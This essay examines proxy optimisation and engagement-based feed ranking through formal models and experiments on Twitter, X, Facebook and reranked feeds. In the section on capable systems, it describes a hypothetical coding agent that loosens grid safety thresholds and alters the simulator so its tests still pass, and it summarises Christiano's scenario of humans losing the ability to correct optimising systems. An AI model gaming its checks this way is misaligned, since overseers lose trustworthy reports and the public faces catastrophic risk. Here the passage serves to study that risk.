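Changing the proxy works better. An attribute's sensitivity is the welfare it adds for each unit of resource it uses. At the start of the content example, A and B are seven times as sensitive as C and D, so A + B is the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equally sensitive, and the designers should stop. If they overshoot to (7, 7, 1, 1), they should switch to C + D. Theorem 3 guarantees that small steps of this kind raise welfare, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy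 any amount of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. The designers name only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the rest fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), they could balance A against C until both reach 5, then do the same with B and D.

This requires designers who know how much every attribute matters at each moment, and a system that moves slowly enough for them to react. Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. He prefers a cruder rule, "chill optimization", which is to build the best proxy you can and stop when things seem to be getting worse. The rule only requires knowing whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult, because some harms take years to appear and things may be getting worse for unrelated reasons. A government that saw teenagers'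 mood decline would still need to know what their mood would have been without the feed.

### Whether proxies are worth using anyway

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues against living by metrics. The paper describes people who take a simplified version of their values from their surroundings and let it dominate their reasoning. For example, somebody buys a Fitbit to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. Other examples include likes on Twitter and citation rates.

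Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks Nguyen hasn't fully explained what. Distortion can't be the whole objection, because every proxy distorts our values by leaving things out, and a distorted guide may still lead to better decisions than a perfect one that nobody can use. Neth's own explanation, given above, is that past some point, raising the proxy lowers the thing we cared about. He regards this as a vindication of Nguyen, and adds that proxies may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard".

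Neth's and Nguyen's views are therefore closer than the title *Against Proxy Optimization* might suggest. Nguyen explicitly excludes people who use a metric "under full reflective control", choosing and adjusting it in light of their richer values. In a Persuasion interview about his book *The Score*, he discusses how metrics both help and harm institutions. But Neth's model holds the person's true values fixed, so it can't represent someone whose values shrink to fit the metric, which is the case that worries Nguyen most. Bob, whom a recommender turned into a contented conspiracy theorist, is an example.

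There are strong practical reasons to use proxies. Spotify's *Proxy metric* notes that retention and other long-term outcomes can take weeks or months to show up. A team that waits 90 days for each result can run very few tests. It can learn much faster from a proxy that responds within days, provided someone has checked that the proxy predicts the outcome. Simple measures are also easier to explain. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, writing about psychological research, describe a trade-off between a proxy's legibility (how easily people can read it) and its fidelity (how well it represents what they care about).

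Neth compares the welfare lost in finding and pursuing what we really value with the welfare lost by maximising the proxy instead. In the content example, the best possible welfare is 20 and fully optimising A + B leaves 14.1, a loss of about 5.9. If measuring diversity and well-being properly would lower welfare by more than that, even fully optimising the proxy would be better than pursuing the true goal. But leaving the feed alone, at 16, would be better than either, and so would optimising the proxy and stopping in time.

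### Very capable systems with fixed goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a bad proxy becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. It studies objectives that the designer fixes at the start and that score only outcomes, not how the system achieves them.

An incompetent system that optimises a proxy is fairly safe. A robot with an untrained controller, for example, just falls over. A very capable system can find extreme outcomes that score well but that nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still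 pass. It scores better on both measures, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information a designer must supply for such an objective to be safe. The minimum grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer. It also grows when the designer can't foresee which outcomes will be achievable, because the objective then has to cover many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues think the coding agent would need more information than a designer could supply. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions.

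Much depends on those assumptions. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with a probability of one in a million, and we want a safe result half the time. The paper's formula for the simplest case then gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many phone photos. This is only a minimum, and safe outcomes may be far rarer than one in 100, but the theorem alone doesn't show that safe objectives are out of reach.

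The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives the system no information about similar outcomes, but people tend to value similar outcomes similarly. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes and expect the problem to remain, but leave a fuller treatment to future work. They also don't settle what happens when designers keep updating the objective, as X does when it changes its weights.

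They are more optimistic about limited optimisation. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy containing very little information about what people want can improve on the status quo if the designer restrains the system by the right amount. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of restraint exist, but not that the designer can find them.

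### Christiano's prediction

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies the worry about proxies to society as a whole, predicting that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping whichever works. That method won't help him figure out whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows that he reached the right answer. Similarly, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

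Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing problems, improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Eventually, he thinks, the system will become too complicated for people to correct unaided, and they will hand that job to machines that are also optimised for something measurable. He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people "really will be getting richer for a while". This makes the prediction hard to test early on, since good economic figures are compatible with both his prediction and a better outcome. The prediction also assumes that researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means building AI systems that try to do what their users want.

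Institutions favoured measurable goals long before machine learning. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and schools have taught to the test for generations. Christiano concedes this but says that machine learning will amplify the tendency, so the question is by how much. A company that can test hundreds of rankings a year will find the weak points in its metric sooner than a ministry that sets targets annually. The company can also correct its metric sooner, if it measures the harm and wants to stop it.

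Another reply is that more capable systems may cope with vaguer goals. You can ask a chat assistant to help you decide how to vote, but you can't give that instruction to a system that only counts clicks. In the discussion below Christiano's essay, one commenter suggests that people will use AI to improve their own reasoning. Another expects reasonably well-aligned AI to help people reverse things like "Facebook click-maximization manipulation".

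I find neither reply decisive, because developers still need something measurable to train the assistant on.

The proxy is often users' ratings, and Marklund and colleagues also count objectives learned from people's choices as proxies. Someone who rates advice on how to vote can tell at once whether it was clear and pleasant to read, but may not find out for years whether it was good.

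## Whether engagement shows what users want

Users of a chat assistant at least rate some of its answers. A feed has to go mostly by engagement. The case for trusting it is the revealed-preference argument, which has four steps:

1. Each person has a single set of preferences, and satisfying them benefits her.
2. Given several options, she picks the one she prefers.
3. Her clicks, replies and time on the app accurately record what she picked.
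4. Therefore, a ranking that raises her engagement gives her more of what benefits her.

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) say that the core premises of current recommender design are that users have a single set of preferences and that they reliably choose what they prefer. They reject both premises.

There are good reasons to treat engagement as evidence of what users want. Behavioural data is plentiful, recording it takes no effort from users, and people who dislike an app can close it. People also use feeds more when posts are ranked by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on this, following a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their time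 on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

But behaviour can depend on things that have little to do with preference. An internal Meta document from 2021 describes an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to switch it on, 0.72% hid the numbers, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Most people probably don't care enough to change the setting, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how many want like counts hidden.

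People also engage with things they dislike. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a bowl of crisps at a party. You eat nearly all of them, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The host can't tell from watching you eat whether you loved the crisps or are hoping the bowl will be put somewhere else.

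Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her interest continues.
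- *p* is the chance that an item pulls her straight on to the next one before she can think about stopping. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

While her interest lasts, she gains v − W from each item. She has a chance of 1 − q of losing interest after each one, so this part of the session averages 1/(1 − q) items. After that, further items are worth nothing to her and each costs W in lost time. She carries on anyway for as long as the items keep pulling her along, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) items. Adding the two parts together gives:

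Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user's reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and can predict how a session will go on average. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app and the session length is zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0. She looks at 10 items on average and gains 10 units of utility. The company could lengthen her sessions by choosing more tempting items, which raises p, or better items, which raises q and v slightly.

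| Average session | Utility if items have more pull | Utility if items are better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 10 (p = 0) | 10 (q = 0.9, v = 2) |
| 14 items | 6 (p = 0.8) | about 14.4 (q = 0.929, v = 2.03) |
| 20 items | 0 (p = 10/11) | 21 (q = 0.95, v = 2.05) |

The company can see only the left-hand column in its session data. If it tested the two changes by counting items viewed, it would approve both equally, although one doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero. If p rises any further, she quits, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then suddenly drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement peaks exactly where utility has fallen to zero.

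Often the same change makes content both harder to put down and more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p, with W and q as before. As p goes from 0 to 0.68, utility rises from 10 to about 14.7 and the average session reaches about 12 items. As p rises further, utility falls to zero while sessions lengthen to nearly 30 items. Some pull is good for the user here, but the company could not tell from the session data that it should stop at 12 items.

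Engagement can mislead even when p is zero. Someone with a leaking tap might watch two clear videos worth 5 units each, or five rambling ones worth 2 each. After subtracting W = 1 for each video, the clear ones leave her 8 units better off and the rambling ones only 5, but she spends longer watching the rambling ones. But if no item has much pull and all are about equally valuable, Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is close to the best a company can do.

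The company in this model is trying to make its users happy but misreads their behaviour. A charity that ran a feed the same way would make the same mistake, so removing the profit motive wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

Asking users to rate their sessions would help. If ratings rise with session length up to a point and then fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. A company could also ask users how much time they meant to spend. With p = 0.8, the user in the table wanted 10 items and looked at 14. However, it would be wrong to aim for zero unwanted use, since people who never open the app also have none. In the example where pull and enjoyment rise together, the best possible session still includes about two unwanted items.

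The model assumes that items are worth nothing once the reflective self has had enough, whereas a hedonist would also count any fun the impulsive self is having. It also assumes that users predict their own weakness correctly, so nobody in the model is worse off, on average, for opening the app. A real person who always wrongly believes she will stop after ten items could be worse off for years.

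### Temptation depends on the alternatives

Anwar and colleagues look at which items people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has some enrichment, meaning the benefit the user really wants, and some temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user picks whatever has the highest score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much enrichment counts when she chooses. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

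The table uses invented numbers and sets λ at 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Good drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Reality show | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Revising for an exam | 12 | 0 | 4.8 |

Suppose the user would otherwise scroll on another app. If a streaming service offers her only the documentary, she scrolls instead and gets 1 unit of enrichment. If it offers the drama, she watches it and gets 6. If it also offers the reality show, she is tempted to watch that instead and gets 2. But if she would otherwise be revising, offering the drama leaves her 6 units worse off, and the service would do better to recommend nothing.

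Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is always to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for what the user might do instead. The proof assumes that the service knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In simulations and on a public dataset of film ratings, their method beat systems that relied on people's choices and systems that recommended only the most enriching items. They haven't shown that it works on live users. The method also depends on people giving enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. They say the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where seeing a post is more or less the same as consuming it.

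### What Twitter users said about their feeds

These models show how engagement could mislead, but not how often it does. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report a study of this question with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for each user. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed.

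Participants then judged both sets of tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and how it affected their view of each side.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
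| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, which gives the revealed-preference argument some support, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The researchers had expected engagement ranking to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that contented users come back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey.

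The SDs here describe the spread of answers about individual tweets, so an effect of 0.18 SD is not comparable with an effect of the same size on life satisfaction. Twitter's ranking also drew on tweets from accounts the participants didn't follow, so the two feeds differed in where the tweets came from as well as how Twitter selected them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Judging 20 tweets one by one also isn't much like scrolling. The audit recorded each feed at a single moment, so it can't establish any lasting effect on political attitudes, which other experiments have tested.

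### Feeds and personal values

A person's view of one tweet may still be a snap judgement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead. They published the study in August 2026 but collected the data in September and October 2024 from 715 American X users. They chose the sample to match quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

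Participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and humility. A browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feed and from the feed of accounts they follow. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with each person's answers.

The accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts at odds with those values. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the team's own account in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

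Replies seem to explain much of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted, often choosing posts they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. That fits X's 2023 code, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to, although Epstein told 404 Media he would need to do more research to be sure.

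The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, largely conceded the point in response, saying that the system's reply predictions had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding. He said that X had since given those predictions 15 times more weight for posts by friends and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he published no data with the claim. If he is right, the 2024 numbers no longer describe the feed, but they still show what an engagement objective did before the change.

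People can want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, might want to read a politician's case for drilling in a national park. When Milli and colleagues asked people directly about tweets, respondents mildly favoured the algorithm's choices overall. The evidence that ranking by engagement departs from people's values is therefore stronger than the evidence that they would rather not see most of what it selects.

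Members of the same team have built an alternative tool that sorts a feed by the values a user picks. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that its order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based order (an average of 0.06, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 reversed). People could recognise a feed sorted by one chosen value 72.6% of the time, but only 61.5% when they chose several.

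### Why asking people isn't a complete answer

When people say what they want, they may describe the person they would like to be. Someone might ask for more investigative journalism and then be happier with football clips. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young American adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person, to try to reduce the temptation to look good. Participants favoured accuracy and diversity but also kept things the person would find entertaining. They considered the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement.

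That suggests people don't ask only for worthy articles when they have to make trade-offs. But the participants didn't have to use the feeds afterwards. The researchers also excluded volunteers whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

People may also ask for a feed that agrees with them. Milli and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

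This may have been partly because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and few of those may have been civil tweets from opponents. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility dropped sharply and the slant towards the reader's own side did not increase. So a feed can give people what they ask for and still serve another goal when ranking posts they like equally.

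Survey results also depend on how the question and answer options are worded. Several people at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get quite different answers. Hardly anyone picks less than a 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube used options ranging from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company can therefore choose a question that justifies a change it already wants to make.

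### What ranking by other signals has cost

Platforms already use more than clicks and likes. Five of the seven companies at the workshop said they asked users about individual posts or videos and used the answers in ranking. Because only a few people answer, the companies train models to predict everyone else's answers. One company reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. This is weak, because the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

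Companies typically test a product change for a week or two, but they may also compare users with a group kept on the old version for six to twelve months. The longer-term goal is often **retention**, or whether people keep coming back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is a better guide to what users want than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. This advantage shrinks if people also open apps on impulse.

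Ranking by something other than engagement has sometimes reduced engagement slightly at first but increased it later. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tried the opposite and removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the ranking that led to less engagement in the long run.

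These figures come from a YouTube executive's recollections, leaked Facebook documents and a journalist's book, so outsiders can't check the methods. Both cases also concern the company's judgement of quality, not what users said they wanted. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used survey answers to rank political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys about individual items improved retention, though several companies had told them privately that at least one such survey predicted it.

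Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a test on more than 10 million users of Facebook's short videos. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model on the answers and modestly boosted videos with high predicted scores. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention also improved, though Meta doesn't say by how much.

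The project also showed that the company's earlier rules were poor at identifying users' interests. According to the survey answers, only 48.3% of the videos those rules had marked as matching someone's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks still did not match.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for another survey-based signal. The signal was better than engagement or other survey measures at predicting whether people would return the next day, especially for users with little history on the platform. Using it in the final stage of ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test.

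In these tests, asking users didn't reduce engagement, so some of engagement ranking's mistakes hurt companies as well as users. But companies have more reason to publish changes that worked than changes that didn't. The questions were also limited, since a video can match your interests perfectly at one in the morning, when you would rather be asleep. Users may also return the next day out of habit.

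Better ratings of individual videos don't necessarily make people noticeably happier overall, either. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people giving the platform the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such comparisons miss how publishers adapt.

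None of this evidence covers the student who ought to be revising. She might give excellent ratings to a change that helped her close the app, but it would look like a failure in any test that measured engagement or return visits.

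## Choosing the comparison: experiments on political feeds

Whether recommending a good drama helps or harms a student depends on whether they would otherwise be scrolling or revising. Researchers call what would have happened otherwise the **counterfactual**. Anyone who judges a feed assumes a counterfactual, and people who disagree about feeds often assume different ones.

Some of the largest experiments on feeds concern politics. Many of them measure **affective polarisation**, which is dislike of people who support the opposing political party. They use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Suppose a woman rates the opposing party at 30 after a year on her usual feed. The table shows invented ratings she would have given in other circumstances.

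| Alternative to her usual feed | Question the comparison answers | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same platform, newest posts first | Is the ranking worse than no ranking? | 29 |
| The same platform, a better ranking | Could the company do better? | 33 |
| She leaves and everybody else stays | Would leaving make her less hostile? | 32 |
| Nobody ever invented ranked feeds | Has the technology changed politics? | Unknown |

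On these numbers, the company's ranking leaves her slightly warmer towards the other party than a chronological feed would have (29) but colder than a better ranking would have (33), so the company and a critic can truthfully make opposite claims about its effect.

Experiments on individual users cannot fill in the last row, because without ranked feeds a user's friends, newspaper and politicians would be different too. Trials that pay people to deactivate their accounts measure only the effect of leaving, since someone who leaves still lives among people who stayed.

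### Switching the ranking off: Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others on the default ranking. The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020. It is the one mentioned earlier, in which people's time on Facebook fell by 20%.

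The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook it also showed them fewer uncivil posts and, as UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports, more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes, although, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, they had expected the change to reduce polarisation over political issues. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that cutting reshared posts, in another experiment from the same project, didn't change political attitudes either.

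The results may mean that ranking has little influence on what people think. But a chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, and its effects may have cancelled out because it showed people less abuse but more dubious news. Three months may also be too short to change people's politics, especially during a bitter campaign when they were hearing about both candidates elsewhere.

Meta's involvement worried some critics. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the academics chose the questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academics had the final say over what they published.

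Those terms didn't stop Meta from changing the feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Their paper did not report the changes.

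Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The original study had found that such content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set to 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them. The ranked feed would still have looked better, but the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This is a rough guide because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't quite match.

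Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues think that isn't enough, because the default ranking itself changed partway through. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject a different criticism, that recent research gave industry partners control over how to code variables. Sandra González-Bailón led one of the project's other papers. Even if she and Lazer are right, Bagchi and colleagues' criticism about the emergency changes still stands. It means that the null result describes Facebook's ranking during an emergency better than its ranking in a normal month, though it doesn't show that the ordinary ranking would have changed people's attitudes.

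### Switching it on as well: X in 2023

In 2023 X let its users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they mostly or always used their assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study.

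Before the experiment, 76% of these people had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure what happens when people start using the algorithm and when they stop. The table gives the averages for all four groups at the end of the experiment.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
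| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made participants 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise Republican issues, such as immigration and crime. It also moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction and raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political attitude, and engagement fell by about 0.06 SD, which could be chance. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarisation, party allegiance or well-being.

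Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' opinions hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

Whom people follow probably explains much of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then changed too. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had already chosen, so they still saw much of the same material in a different order.

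A study that only switches a ranked feed off therefore compares people who use the algorithm with people who recently stopped. Neither group shows what people would think if they had never used it. The Facebook study made this kind of comparison, so its null result is compatible with an effect from years earlier. But the mechanism may be weaker on Facebook, where many people's connections are friends and relatives they already knew.

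The table fits this explanation quite well. On the three political questions, people who had used the algorithm for only seven weeks answered much like long-standing users, while those who had avoided it still answered differently. But the researchers didn't decide who started on which feed. People on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to be white, to have a degree and to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample for these differences and still found an effect only when people switched the algorithm on. They can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For example, someone who has turned off an algorithm may like to be in control, and may react differently when a researcher turns it back on.

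### Moving hostile posts up or down

These experiments compared an existing ranking with no ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested whether a different ranking would change how people feel about their political opponents. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024.

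Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model before they saw it. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About one post in ten met this standard during the first three days, when the extension changed nothing. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. The comparison groups' feeds kept their usual order.

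People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for both parties. In short surveys the extension placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

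The extension reduced one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and increased the other's by only 23%, yet both groups' feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding hostile posts may have more effect than removing them, or the changes may only appear similar because the estimates are so imprecise. Either way, a company couldn't assume that halving hostile content would halve its effect.

It's also unclear how the change would affect engagement on X. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* and ScienceBlog both report that, in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

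Piccardi's and Gauthier's results are compatible, because X's ranking may be no more polarising than a chronological feed, while a ranking designed to reduce hostility does better than both. These three feeds correspond to the ratings of 30, 29 and 33 in the invented example at the start of this section.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

Ten days on one platform is a short test. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for redesigned feeds, led to a much longer one. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election. A browser extension gave each person the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives:

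- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
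- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

The last three came from the competition, and the organisers chose the other two themselves. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but Piccardi's figure covers only feelings towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5-degree narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own.

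American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of that rise. That sounds more impressive than 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, though both descriptions are correct.

The team tested ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result passed only the usual 5% threshold. If the rankings had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, at least one would pass that threshold by chance about 40% of the time. A fluke is less likely because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and Piccardi's smaller study had found something similar. Individually, only *Add News* and the version that pushed down toxic posts had significant effects, of 0.044 and 0.042 SD. Promoting constructive posts may therefore not be enough on its own, but the difference between the two bridging versions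 was not statistically significant.

People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best available even for keeping people on the site, at least for these users on their computers. This suggests that companies adopting such rankings needn't always choose between less hostility and more use. But the result varied by design, and *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X.

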